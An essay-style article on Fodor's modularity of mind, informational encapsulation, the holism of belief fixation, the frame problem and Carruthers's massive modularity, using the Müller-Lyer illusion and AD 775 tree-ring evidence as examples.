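# Non-modular central cognition and massive modularity as a test of whether a system is one mind

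## Modules, central thinking and what it means to be one mind

The modularity of mind is the idea that a mind consists, at least in part, of modules, which are specialised mental mechanisms that each do one kind of job and work largely on their own. The standard examples are vision and the understanding of speech. Modularity is a claim about cognitive architecture, which Samuels (2026), in *Modularity*, describes as the relatively fixed computing systems and structures that carry out mental processes. Two people can know very different things and still have the same architecture, much as two phones of the same model can hold different photographs.

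Researchers disagree about how much of the mind is modular. On one view, only peripheral systems such as perception are modular, and something of another kind does the thinking. On the other view, the thinking is modular too. The dispute bears on when a collection of parts amounts to one mind and when it is only a federation, a system of specialists that cooperate while each forms its own conclusions from its own information. This question is usually asked about people, but it also arises for a language model (a neural network that learns to predict text and can also answer questions and act through tools) and for a team of agents, which are language models that each run in a loop with their own instructions, context and tools.

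### Fodor's picture of the mind

Philosophers have divided the mind into parts since antiquity. The traditional parts, or faculties, were general powers such as memory, judgment and imagination that applied to every subject. On this view, people used the same faculty of judgment to distinguish weight from mass and torts from misdemeanours. Around 1800 Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, proposed dividing the mind by subject instead. On his account, a musician had an aptitude for music with its own memory and judgment, separate from those used for mathematics. Gall also believed that the shape of the skull showed how strong each aptitude was, and when phrenology fell into disrepute, so did the rest of his theory.

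The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) revived Gall's idea. Fodor held that thinking is computation over representations in the brain, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* explains. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) asked which of the mind's computing systems follow Gall's plan. He concluded that Gall was roughly right about the systems that take in information about the world but probably wrong about the systems used for thinking.

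Suppose someone in the next room shouts that the kettle is boiling. The hearer's ear turns vibrations in the air into nerve signals, ideally without adding or losing any information. The sound alone does not determine which words the speaker said, so an input system for language infers them using a stored grammar and vocabulary. The result goes to the central systems, which combine perception and memory across different subjects to settle what to believe and do. Using these systems, the hearer may recall that the kettle broke on Tuesday and that the speaker likes jokes, and decide to stay in the chair. If the hearer had decided to get up, other systems would have turned that decision into movement. Fodor calls the process by which someone comes to accept, keep or drop a belief "belief fixation", and it is one of the main jobs of the central systems.

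Input systems, Fodor argued, are modules. He gave nine marks by which to recognise one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists in his order:

1. Domain specificity. The mechanism handles a narrow class of inputs, such as faces or sentences.
2. Mandatory operation. It runs whether or not the person wants it to. Native speakers of English cannot hear English as mere noise.
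3. Limited central accessibility. The person can report its results but not the steps that led to them.
4. Fast processing. It finishes within about half a second.
5. Informational encapsulation. It can consult only its input and its own store.
6. Shallow outputs. It delivers everyday categories such as "dog" or "chair", not theoretical ones such as "proton".
7. Fixed neural architecture. It runs on particular circuits in the brain.
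8. Characteristic breakdowns. Damage can destroy it and spare the rest, as when someone loses the ability to recognise faces and little else.
9. Characteristic development. It matures on a regular timetable. Children everywhere produce single words at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24.

Fodor declined to define modularity strictly, and called a system modular when it has features like these "to some interesting extent". The nine features don't count equally. Encapsulation is close to essential, and it helps to explain several of the others. A mechanism with little information to search can be fast, and one that isn't affected by a person's wishes will run even when the person doesn't want it to.

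Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, described thinking as the reverse of perception in almost every respect: slow, deep, largely under voluntary control, spread diffusely through the brain and, above all, unencapsulated. A person working out what to believe can combine facts from seemingly unrelated subjects.

### Encapsulation and the Müller-Lyer illusion

Encapsulation is easiest to see in a reflex. If an old friend jabs a finger towards someone's eye, the person blinks even if he is certain that the friend would never hurt him. A chess move, by contrast, depends on what the player believes about the position and the opponent, and on whether he is trying to win. In Fodor's view, perception involves inference, as choosing a chess move does, but that inference, like the blink, is unaffected by most of what the person knows.

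His shortest argument for this uses a drawing that the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published in 1889. It shows two lines of equal length with fins at their ends. On one line the fins fold back over the line, as on a double-headed arrow. On the other they spread outwards, which makes the line look longer. A viewer who measures the lines will believe that they are equal, but the second will still look longer. Wanting the illusion to stop does not help either. So at least some visual processes do not use everything the viewer believes, even about the lines in view.

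Fodor considered three possibilities, in which perception uses none of a person's background information, some of it, or all of it. The first is ruled out because what reaches the eye or ear is too meagre to account for what people perceive, so perception must add something. The third has evidence against it, because illusions persist even when people know they are illusions. That leaves the second, which Fodor's modules fit. A module in his sense is a special-purpose computer with its own database and no access to at least some of the information that other mental processes can use. The language system, for instance, uses only the sound of an utterance and a stored grammar.

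Fodor thought this arrangement made biological sense. An animal needs to detect quickly what is in front of it, and a false alarm usually does little harm. An animal that saw what it expected or hoped to see would not survive long. Slower, better-informed systems can correct the first impression.

In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues showed the Müller-Lyer figure to members of more than a dozen societies. They reported a large effect among students in Illinois and hardly any among San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa, and suggested that people learn the illusion by growing up among carpentered corners. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this is almost certainly wrong. The illusion also occurs in other animals, in senses other than sight, and in people born blind who later gained their vision, and the older cross-cultural data are inconsistent.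 Fodor's argument does not depend on their being right. Even if years among right angles do shape the visual system, what a viewer knows today may still not change how the figure looks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich, who used the cultural findings against Fodor, accepted that nothing in those findings shows current knowledge altering the illusion.

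Other experiments challenge the modularity of perception more seriously. In one, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged the target to be farther away than people who had thrown a light one. The effect vanished when a later study told participants to judge strictly by how things looked, which suggests that the effort had changed their judgment rather than their vision. A result from speech is harder to explain away. Experimenters removed the first sound of a word, leaving only "eel", and listeners heard "wheel" if the sentence ended with "axle" and "peel" if it ended with "orange". A stored vocabulary cannot explain why they heard one word rather than the other, since it contains both.

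It is therefore still disputed whether perception is as sealed off as Fodor supposed. This matters less for the question of unity than it might seem. If more of what a person knows affects how things look than Fodor thought, just as much of it can still affect what the person believes.

### Encapsulation, domain specificity and inaccessibility

Three of the nine marks are limits of some kind, and discussions of modularity often run them together.

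Encapsulation limits the information that a mechanism can use. For example, the visual system cannot use the ruler measurement of the two lines. Domain specificity limits the questions that a mechanism can answer, so a mechanism for recognising faces cannot analyse the grammar of a sentence. Inaccessibility limits how much of a mechanism's processing is available to the rest of the mind. A listener's language system probably has to analyse the sounds of a spoken sentence, then its words, then its syntax, but the listener is aware only of what the speaker meant and cannot report the earlier stages.

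Fodor stressed that a system can be domain specific without being encapsulated, and vice versa. Domain specificity concerns the range of questions a system answers, while encapsulation concerns how little information it can consult in answering them. A mechanism that only chose chess moves, but could use anything its owner knew, including the opponent's debts and how badly the opponent had slept, would be domain specific and completely unencapsulated. A system that answered questions on any subject by consulting only one short almanac would be encapsulated but not domain specific.

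The almanac case matters because breadth is easy to mistake for integration. A system's ability to talk about law, cookery and astronomy shows that it isn't confined to one domain, but not that information about astronomy could ever affect its conclusions about cookery. To find that out, someone has to examine what information the system uses to produce each answer.

### What "one mind" can mean

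The main rival to Fodor's view is massive modularity, the thesis that the whole mind consists of modules, including the parts that reason and plan. Its defenders, among them the philosopher Peter Carruthers, use "module" in weaker senses than Fodor's. Samuels notes that they tend to emphasise specialised function rather than encapsulation.

On Fodor's picture, the central systems are an obvious place to look for the unity of a mind, because they can draw on everything the person has seen and remembered. A mind made entirely of modules has no such obvious place, and at first sight it looks like a federation. Whether it is one mind depends on what "one mind" means, and the phrase has at least three senses.

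Being one mind can mean having one stream of consciousness, so that whatever the system experiences at a given moment, it experiences together. It can also mean having one set of connected beliefs and aims, so that what the system learns in one place can alter what it thinks and does in another. Or it can mean being a single responsible party, which others can hold to a promise or blame for a harm.

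In ordinary adults the three usually go together, so everyday speech needs only one phrase for them, but they can separate. A patient under general anaesthetic has no stream of consciousness but keeps her beliefs and plans. A small child has connected beliefs long before anyone would hold him to a contract. A company can be liable for a faulty product even if its sales staff never learned what its engineers knew, and few people would say it has a stream of consciousness. The Müller-Lyer figure also separates them slightly. A viewer who has measured the lines sees them as unequal and judges them equal at the same moment and in the same consciousness, although the visual system does not use the judgment.

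### The holism test

Fodor's work helps with the second sense, connected beliefs and aims, because that sense concerns the routes by which information travels. His work suggests what may be called the holism test, on which a system is one mind to the degree that everything it knows can bear on each belief it forms. The name comes from Fodor's view that belief fixation is holistic, meaning that any known fact may turn out to be relevant to any belief, and that support for a belief depends partly on the belief system as a whole. The test goes beyond that view by applying Fodor's account of how a mind works to the question of whether a system is one mind.

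Suppose a woman reads that a bridge will close on Friday and remembers that her brother plans to drive over it that day. She can combine the two facts and conclude that he will be late. Now suppose that one clerk in an office has read the notice and another keeps the brother's diary. If the clerks never speak, nobody draws the conclusion, though the office in a loose sense has both facts. By the holism test, the woman is one mind as far as these facts go, and the office is not.

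To pass the test, a system must be able to use any piece of its knowledge in forming any belief to which that knowledge is relevant. It doesn't have to review everything it knows each time, which nobody does. The test concerns what the system believes, not how things appear to it. Someone who measures the Müller-Lyer lines still sees them as unequal, because her visual system takes no account of the ruler. But she uses the measurement to conclude that they are equal, so she passes the test, at least for this belief.

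The proposal comes in two forms, and a person could consistently accept either without the other. The first is that a system is one mind only if everything it knows can bear on each belief it forms. A single mind with some of its knowledge sealed off from the rest would show that this condition is not necessary. The second is that a system is one mind if everything it knows can bear on each belief it forms. A group of minds that pooled all their knowledge but remained several, perhaps because each kept its own aims, would show that the condition is not sufficient. Neither form is obviously true, and Fodor's account of perception and thought does not by itself establish either.

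## Why forming a belief may draw on everything a mind knows

Fodor could cite illusions as evidence for his view of perception, but he had no comparable evidence about thinking. In 1985 he wrote that psychologists knew so little about the higher faculties that it was hard even to say which ones there were. He therefore argued indirectly, from the way scientists decide which theories to accept. Scientists publish much of their reasoning, which makes it easier to study than private thought.

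The argument comes in the fourth part of *The Modularity of Mind*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out in numbered steps. With the comparison to science added as a premise of its own, the premises are:

1. Central systems carry out belief fixation.
2. Belief fixation resembles confirmation in science, the process by which evidence comes to support one theory over another.
3. Scientific confirmation is holistic in both of the ways Fodor had in mind. It is isotropic (any known fact may be relevant to any belief) and Quinean (support for a belief depends partly on the whole belief system, for example on its simplicity).
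4. An informationally encapsulated system cannot carry out an isotropic and Quinean process.
5. Modules are informationally encapsulated.

It follows that central systems are not modules. "Quinean" refers to the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who compared human knowledge to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When an observation surprises people, they can revise any of many beliefs to accommodate it.

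The first premise is close to a definition, since central systems are the ones that settle what a person believes. This includes beliefs about things in plain view, such as the belief that the two Müller-Lyer lines are equal.

The second premise is more substantial. Most inferences that lead to beliefs are non-demonstrative, meaning the evidence supports the conclusion without guaranteeing it. A wet pavement suggests rain, but a street-cleaning lorry would also have wet it, so whether to believe it rained depends on what else one knows, such as which day the lorry comes. Scientists are in the same position, because more than one theory can fit any set of data. Fodor described scientific discovery as ordinary thinking "writ large".

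### How a tree ring can bear on the Sun

To illustrate isotropy, Fodor said that "our botany constrains our astronomy", in principle, if someone can think of a way to connect the two. Tree-ring researchers have since provided a real case.

Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, produce carbon-14 in the atmosphere. Trees take in carbon from the air and add a ring of wood each year, so each ring preserves a sample of that year's carbon. An older carbon-14 record, with one value for every five years, showed three periods in the past 3,000 years when the level had risen unusually fast. Researchers had examined two of them closely and found no jump within a single year. In *A signature of cosmic-ray increase in AD 774-775 from tree rings*, Miyake and colleagues (2012) measured carbon-14 in the eighth-century rings of Japanese cedars and found that it had risen by about 1.2 percent in no more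 than a year, some 20 times the normal rate of variation, as Richard Lovett reported for *Nature* at the time.

Suppose an astronomer thinks there is a 0.02 probability that an extreme burst of particles from the Sun struck the Earth in about 775. (The probabilities in this example are invented.) Suppose also that a spike like the one in the cedars would appear with probability 0.9 if there had been such a burst, and with probability 0.01 if there had not. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the astronomer should assign to the burst after learning about the spike:

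P(burst | spike) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.018 / 0.0278 ≈ 0.65

A fact about old wood has raised the probability from one in fifty to nearly two in three. A system with the same astronomical knowledge but no access to facts about trees would stay at one in fifty, however long it worked on the problem.

In fact, Miyake's team thought the Sun an unlikely source, and a nearby supernova was one of the alternatives. In *The AD775 cosmic event revisited*, Usoskin and colleagues (2013) confirmed the spike in German oak but argued that the first team had greatly overestimated the event by using the wrong model of the carbon cycle, the movement of carbon between the air, the oceans and living things. With a better model, the rings pointed to a solar event that was very strong but not inexplicably so. A matching spike of beryllium-10 in ice cores from both Greenland and Antarctica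 then helped to rule out gamma rays as the cause, according to *Full Dynamical Model (SOCOL:14C-Ex) of 14C Atmospheric Production and Transport* (2026). *Modelling Cosmic Radiation Events in the Tree-ring Radiocarbon Record* (2022) reports a wide consensus that the Sun was responsible, although the event would have to have been more than ten times as large as the Carrington event of 1859, the most significant solar storm recorded with instruments.

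The dispute over the carbon cycle shows how strong a property isotropy is. Suppose the invented astronomer accepts a carbon model on which no burst from the Sun could produce so large a spike. The spike must then have some other cause, so its probability is 0.01 with or without a burst, and the probability of a burst stays at 0.02. If the astronomer corrects the carbon model, the same tree rings raise the probability of a burst to 0.65. So a belief about oceans and air can determine whether tree rings are evidence about the Sun. Nobody could have listed in advance every subject that matters to solar physics, because what is relevant to a belief depends on what else the thinker believes.

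The astronomer with the wrong carbon model and the system without access to botany both answer 0.02, so their answers alone don't show that one had considered the rings and the other could not. The difference appears only when someone corrects the carbon model and the astronomer's answer changes. David Caplan made a related point about perception in a commentary printed with Fodor's 1985 summary of the book. Very little of what a person knows helps to identify the syntax of a sentence, so a language system with access to all of it might still look encapsulated. To test whether a belief can draw on certain information, an investigator has to choose information that would change the belief if it were used.

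Fodor regarded analogy as the purest case of isotropy, because it depends on carrying an idea between subjects that had seemed unrelated. In 1838 Charles Darwin read Thomas Malthus's essay on human population, which argued that people multiply faster than their food supply. Darwin saw that the same must be true of animals and plants, and that those with useful variations would tend to survive the resulting competition. A mechanism that could consult only facts about animals and plants could not have drawn on Malthus's essay.

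A chain of causes connects tree rings to the Sun, and someone who knew the chain could work out that the two subjects should share information. But an analogy can connect subjects without such a chain, as the growth of the English population had no effect on the beaks of finches in the Galápagos. A designer who gave each mechanism access to information about everything that affects its own subject would still leave out the connections that analogies use.

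### Why the whole belief system matters

Two theories can fit every observation equally well, yet one can have more support because it is simpler or more conservative. A more conservative theory lets people keep more of what they already believe. Fodor argued that a theory's simplicity and conservatism depend on its relation to the whole body of scientific belief, which is what he meant by calling confirmation Quinean.

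For example, in 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years, given the sources of heat then known. That seemed too short for the slow processes that many geologists and biologists had described. Researchers could suppose that the Sun was much older and had an unknown source of heat, or they could accept a young Sun and revise their views about rocks and species. The table gives invented figures for how many existing beliefs people would have to change under each theory.

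| Theory | Changes in astronomy | Changes elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the Sun is old | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B: the Sun is young | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The young Sun requires one change to beliefs in astronomy and the old Sun requires three, so a thinker who counts only those changes will prefer the young Sun. Another thinker, who counts the changes to all beliefs, will prefer the old Sun, because it still requires only three while the young Sun requires seven. They disagree because the first thinker considered only part of what people believed, not because either of them miscounted or missed an observation.

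The result also depends on which beliefs the thinker counts. The young-Sun theory still wins if the count includes one of the six changes outside astronomy. The theories tie if it includes two, and the old-Sun theory wins if it includes three or more. Someone who could choose which beliefs to count could therefore make either theory win, and counting the whole system removes that choice.

Counting changed beliefs is a crude measure of conservatism, because six beliefs can be written as one long belief, and giving up a belief about a minor date is a smaller change than giving up a law of physics. Weighting each change would be better, but a total over part of a belief system can still rank two theories differently from a total over all of it.

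This makes the Quinean property harder to satisfy than isotropy. A colleague could mention the cedar rings in one sentence to an astronomer, who could then use the information. But the astronomer could not learn from any single fact how much a young Sun would disrupt the rest of science. Someone would have to work out the consequences for geology and biology and add them up. A system might therefore be able to use any fact it knew, one at a time, and still be unable to judge how well a theory fitted with everything else.

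### Whether one person thinks as science does

All of this describes science, but Fodor's conclusion is about individual minds. Steven Pinker (2005), in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, objects that scientific and individual reasoning work very differently. Thousands of scientists may contribute to a single inference over centuries, using instruments and mathematics, sharing their results in journals and criticising one another's mistakes. Histories of science leave out many of the false starts, such as cold fusion, which makes the reasoning look better than it was. A person using common sense has one brain and a few seconds. Pinker doubts that a typical person, working alone and unprompted, would work out that metals need not be solid. Peter Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, likewise thinks that Fodor's description of human thought makes it look harder to explain than it is.

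The tree-ring case fits Pinker's description well. The researchers who discovered the spike doubted the explanation that their field now accepts. Another team corrected the carbon model, and further work on polar ice ruled out gamma rays as the cause. The case shows what a research community can do, but whether such a community could count as one mind is a separate question.

Fodor anticipated the objection in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), noting that someone might say science is social whereas everyday thinking happens in single heads. His whole reply, which Pinker quotes, was that it seemed "wildly implausible" that the structure of human cognition had changed radically a few hundred years ago. Pinker calls this a non sequitur because the objection contrasts one mind with the whole of science, not modern minds with older ones.

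Pinker is right about the reply as Fodor gave it, but a fuller version of the reply is more persuasive. Journals can carry a finding from one scientist to another, but someone still has to see that carbon in a cedar is evidence about the Sun. If scientists can make such connections with brains much like those of their ancestors, the ability is probably an ordinary human one, older than science.

Everyday life has many smaller examples. Suppose a woman hears that a burst pipe has closed the local nursery. She remembers that a colleague's daughter goes there and that the colleague has the deciding vote at that afternoon's meeting, so she concludes that the budget may not pass. Within seconds she has used a fact about plumbing to revise a belief about office politics, though nobody had told her that the two subjects were connected.

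This defence works much better for isotropy than for the Quinean property. The woman did not have to compare the simplicity of two whole systems of belief. When scientists make such comparisons, as in the dispute over the age of the Sun, many people with different kinds of knowledge usually argue for years. Fodor offers little evidence that one person makes these comparisons privately when deciding what to believe.

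Pinker also argues that people's decisions are less reliable than Fodor assumes. He notes that investors during the dot-com bubble relied on what everyone else was doing, on a brother-in-law's advice or on a confident stranger who telephoned. This is evidence that people don't weigh each decision against everything they know, but not that their thinking is encapsulated. Someone who buys shares because of a brother-in-law's tip is reasoning isotropically, even if unwisely, because they are using a belief about a relative to settle a question about the stock market.

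Fuller and Samuels (2014), in *Scientific Inference and Ordinary Cognition*, criticise the analogy on other grounds, arguing that Fodor confuses several distinct claims about holism in science. It is easy to confuse a claim about what counts as evidence for what with a claim about how people think. The cedar rings were evidence about the Sun long before anyone measured them, but that doesn't show how anyone's mind is designed. Fodor's conclusion about cognitive architecture requires that people be able to make such connections. Cases like the burst pipe show that they often can, but no limited set of examples could show that a person can connect any two things he or she knows.

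### Three ways to resist the conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls processes "global" if they are isotropic and Quinean, and it identifies three ways to block Fodor's argument. A critic can deny that central processes are global, that global processes require an unencapsulated system, or that modules must be encapsulated.

In *Too Little and Too Latent*, the psychologist John Morton (1985) gave an early argument against the view that central processes are global. He wrote that, unlike Fodor, he could not claim to believe in the integrity of his own belief system. Many people could admit something similar. For example, someone may know that a shop closes early on Wednesdays and still set out for it on a Wednesday afternoon.

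The encyclopedia finds this response only slightly appealing. It argues that central processes may be less global than science, but that it is hard to deny they are fairly global, which is all Fodor's argument needs. On its account, the more global a process is, the less modular the system that carries it out. If human thinking is only fairly global, then, the argument shows that central systems are far from modular, but not that everything a person knows is available for every belief. Anyone who uses the holism test should therefore expect ordinary people to do well on it, but not perfectly.

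According to the encyclopedia, denying the link between global processes and unencapsulated systems is the least attractive option, because the link seems to be true by definition. If a system can never consult a fact that might be relevant to one of its beliefs, then its way of forming beliefs is not isotropic, however well the system is engineered internally.

Pinker describes constraint satisfaction networks, in which each unit stands for a possible state of affairs and has a value for how likely that state is to be true. The units are linked, so a high value for one state raises the values of states consistent with it and lowers the values of states that conflict with it. The values keep changing until the network settles into a stable pattern.

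Pinker's example is a Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that can be seen facing either of two directions. Some units stand for readings of a single corner, such as its being nearer than another corner. Readings that belong to the same cube strengthen one another and weaken their rivals, so the network settles on one consistent cube. No unit processes the whole drawing. Pinker compares the process to a soap film, which takes the shape with the smallest area because each part pulls on its neighbours.

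Networks like this are consistent with the premise, because information from any part can spread to the rest, so the network as a whole is unencapsulated. But they show that a global process doesn't need a global mechanism at its centre, since parts that each respond only to their neighbours can together produce a result that depends on all of them. Fodor's argument therefore rules out that the belief-forming system as a whole is encapsulated, but not that it has many narrow parts.

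Most defenders of massive modularity deny that modules have to be encapsulated. Carruthers accepts that massive modularity would not be remotely plausible if "module" meant what Fodor meant by it. In a 2006 book he removed encapsulation, fast processing, shallow outputs and significant innateness from the definition, and he later dropped domain specificity too.

Carruthers keeps a weaker requirement, which he calls wide-scope encapsulation: while it works, a system can use some information from outside itself, but not all of it. He calls a system narrow-scope encapsulated if it can use no outside information while it works, which is how the encyclopedia understands Fodor's term "encapsulated". The philosopher Jesse Prinz has pointed out that a wide-scope encapsulated system would count as unencapsulated in Fodor's sense.

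Two kinds of limit can keep a mind from using everything it knows when it forms a belief. One is a limit on how many facts it can consider at once. A mind with this limit could still be isotropic, since any fact could bear on any belief, but it might have trouble with Quinean judgments, which depend on many beliefs together. The other kind prevents some knowledge from ever affecting certain beliefs, and a mind limited in this way would fail the holism test for those beliefs.

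The encyclopedia concludes that Fodor's argument does not work against modules that are only wide-scope encapsulated. It adds that this shows only that central systems might be modular in a sense other than Fodor's, and that his original argument still holds. Encapsulation helped to explain why brain damage can remove one ability and leave others intact, and the looser definition of a module is less useful for explaining this.

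Fodor and Carruthers disagree less than their slogans suggest, since both can accept that a person deciding what to believe uses information from many subjects. They differ over whether specialised parts could do this, and Fodor was pessimistic about explaining it at all. He argued that scientists can study a module separately because it works in much the same way alone as it does within the mind. They cannot isolate part of a global system, because what each part does depends on the rest. His "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science" holds that the more global a mental process is, the less anyone understands it. He thought global processes were especially hard to model on a computer, since a program would have to take account of all its stored information without searching through all of it.

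## How a thinker finds what is relevant without checking everything

Fodor illustrated the difficulty with a robot that has to telephone Mary and ask whether she will be late for dinner. The robot finds her number in the directory and starts to dial. Dialling has many effects, such as preventing anyone else from ringing that telephone and moving the robot's finger to a new place. The robot now has to work out which of its beliefs are out of date. Its belief about Mary's number might be one of them, so it stops, looks the number up again and starts to dial, which raises the same question.

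The frame problem, as it applies to belief fixation, is how to find which beliefs a new fact or action should change without examining them all. For example, any adult knows that dialling a phone number doesn't change it, but it is harder to explain how people ignore that possibility, and countless others like it, without first considering each one. A robot that rechecked all its beliefs after every movement would never finish the call, but it would miss changes that matter if it rechecked none.

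### The logical problem and the relevance problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, named the frame problem in 1969, and they meant something narrower by it. They wanted to describe actions in logic so that a program could prove that a plan would work. One of their examples also involved a telephone. To prove that one person could get into conversation with another, they had to assume that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They had to add this assumption because a statement of what an action changes doesn't imply that everything else stays the same. A description may need a separate statement for every action and every fact that the action leaves alone, so 50 actions and 1,000 facts could require up to 50,000 statements.

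Logicians have since found shorter ways to write this. One is a general rule that a fact stays the same unless the description lists something that changes it. With that rule, the robot can dial without a separate statement about Mary's number.

But someone still has to write the list of what changes what, and outside a small artificial world the list has no obvious end. Suppose the robot hears a recording that Mary's number is no longer in use. It should now doubt the number, and perhaps also her address and whether she received the invitation it posted last week. In *Holism Without Tears*, McClamrock (1989) describes a brand of coffee affecting a vote, which nobody listing the things that affect votes would have included. Someone notices the brand he is drinking, remembers that all the good people are boycotting it, and realises that the friend who bought it can't be one of them. So he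 stops letting that friend persuade him to vote Republican.

This second difficulty, the relevance problem, follows from isotropy. If any known fact may bear on any belief, a thinker cannot tell in advance which facts are safe to ignore.

### What a full check would cost

The time it takes to examine everything depends on what the examination involves. Looking at each belief once is quick, at least for a computer. A program that reads a million records a second can check a million beliefs in one second and ten million in ten seconds.

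However, checking beliefs one at a time, or even in pairs, will not reveal every conflict between them. Suppose someone believes that Ann or Ben has the key, that Ann doesn't have it, and that Ben doesn't have it. Any two of these beliefs are consistent, so the conflict shows up only when all three are considered together.

A truth table is the textbook way to find such conflicts. It has one row for each combination of true and false values for the simple statements that make up the beliefs, and the beliefs are consistent if they are all true in at least one row. Each extra independent statement doubles the number of rows, so 30 statements give 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824) rows. The times below assume a machine that checks a billion rows a second.

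| Independent statements | Rows in the truth table | Time to check every row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 1 second |
| 60 | about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | about 37 years |
| 150 | about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ | about 4.5 × 10²⁸ years |

Checking 150 statements for consistency by testing every combination of true and false would take a computer longer than the universe has existed, which is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years, and most people know more than 150 things about their own kitchens. Stephens (2014), in *Framing the web*, explains that the philosopher Christopher Cherniak used a similar example to argue that people cannot be checking their beliefs this way. Cherniak called the fixed limits on human time and mental capacity the "finitary predicament". He proposed a modest standard of rationality, on which a person with inconsistent beliefs would sometimes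 eliminate some of the inconsistencies. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, some epistemologists have concluded that complete consistency is the wrong standard for human beings, because nobody could check for it.

Programmers have much better methods than truth tables, and these can often check thousands of statements quickly, but nobody has found one that is fast in every case. Computer scientists call a problem like this intractable. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, explain that solving an intractable problem takes astronomical resources for all but trivially small inputs. Finding the action with the highest expected benefit is also intractable if the method has to work in any situation an agent might face.

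Some of the judgments that Fodor called Quinean take less computation than this. A thinker that already knows which beliefs a new theory would overturn can count them by looking at each one once. But working out the theory's consequences takes a lot of computation, because a consequence may follow only from several beliefs together.

### Fodor's dilemma about computation

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, Fodor argued that there was another obstacle besides time. On the theory he had defended for decades, thinking is computation, and a computer responds to the form of its symbols, meaning their parts and how those parts are arranged. Form is local, so a mental representation has the same form in every train of thought, just as a word has the same spelling in every sentence.

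A thought's effect on the simplicity of a plan depends on the plan. Fodor's example was the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow, which complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. Since the thought has the same form in both cases, Fodor asked how a process that responds only to form could register the difference.

One answer is to treat the whole belief system as a single representation. The way a thought fits with everything else is then part of that representation's form, which a computer can respond to. But every inference, even one about whether to carry an umbrella, would have to process the entire system, which Fodor thought was out of the question. He therefore saw a dilemma between computations on small representations, which would miss global properties, and computations on the whole system, which would require too much processing.

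Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, reject the first half of the dilemma. They argue that Fodor confused what a belief contributes with the effect of that contribution. A gram of matter has the same mass wherever it is, but adding it to the Moon hardly changes the Moon's size, while adding it to a star on the brink of collapse could change the star's size enormously. Fodor had made the same distinction himself. A three-word sentence adds three words to any text, but whether the new total is odd or even depends on how many words the text already had.

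The thought about the wind can work in the same way. Suppose a program lists what each step of a plan requires and compares a new belief with each item on the list. "No wind" conflicts with an item in the sailing plan but with nothing in the driving plan, so the result depends on the plan even though every comparison is local.

A defender of Fodor might say that simplicity differs from these examples because the simplicity of a whole is just the sum of the simplicity of its parts. Ludwig and Schneider answer with a geometrical model in which a shape is simpler the fewer sides it has. Filling the notch of a six-sided L-shaped figure with a small square produces a large square with four sides. Placing the same small square beside a large one, with their bottom edges in line, turns a four-sided figure into a six-sided one. The small square therefore makes one figure simpler and the other more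 complex, although it has four sides in both cases.

These examples show that local computation can respond to a global property. They don't show that human thinking works this way. Ludwig and Schneider think it probably does, but treat the question as one for research. They also say that the relevance problem would remain. It is easy to compare "no wind" with the ten steps of a plan, but much harder to compare it with every belief a person has, so some process has to select the comparisons worth making.

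Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, questions both of Fodor's starting points. A computer that stores "A" and "if A then B" will produce "B" only if it has a rule for doing so. The same symbols might do nothing in another machine, so a symbol's role in a computation already depends on the larger system. Wilson also doubts that thinking is as global as Fodor supposed. Good reasoners should prefer simple theories, other things being equal, but it doesn't follow that people measure the simplicity of everything they believe. This objection, like the doubts about comparing one person with science, weakens the case for the Quinean property more than the case for isotropy.

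### Carruthers's argument from tractability

Fodor took the cost of global thinking as a sign that nobody understood it. Carruthers took it as evidence that the thinking parts of the mind must be modular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument in steps:

1. The mind works by computation.
2. Every mental process must be tractable, so that a brain with limited time and energy can carry it out.
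3. Only wide-scope encapsulated systems, which cannot use all the information outside them, can work tractably.
4. The mind must therefore consist entirely of wide-scope encapsulated systems.
5. So the mind is probably massively modular.

Carruthers also argues for massive modularity from evolution and from animal minds. But in *On Fodor's Problem* he describes the argument from tractability as the only one that supports the thesis itself, since the others show at most that a mind contains some modules. His main reason for the third step is that a process that had to consult all, or even a large part, of a person's beliefs would have to deal with an unmanageable number of combinations.

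Carruthers considers several ways to limit a system and argues that limiting the store of information its process can draw on makes the work manageable. Limiting the questions it accepts isn't enough, because a system that accepted only questions about plants might still consult every belief its owner had to answer them. Fixing the system's procedure isn't enough either, because a fixed procedure might require every belief at once.

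However, "cannot use all the information" can mean two things. A system might have no access to some of the information, or it might have access to all of it but only enough time to consult a small part. The encyclopedia's version of the argument concerns lack of access. Carruthers's 2006 definition of wide-scope encapsulation can also be met by a mere shortage of time, which the holism test allows.

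### Access to everything, use of a little

Samuels challenged the third step in 2005. According to the encyclopedia, he argued that a tractable process must avoid looking at everything, but that it can still have access to any particular thing.

An ordinary database can reach any of its records without reading them all. Suppose it holds a million records and has an alphabetical index of about a million terms. To find a term, a program compares it with the middle entry, discards the half of the index that can't contain it, and repeats this on the remaining half. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, the search takes about 20 comparisons. If the term leads to 20 records, the program reads only those and leaves the other 999,980 unread, though a different query could have reached any of them.

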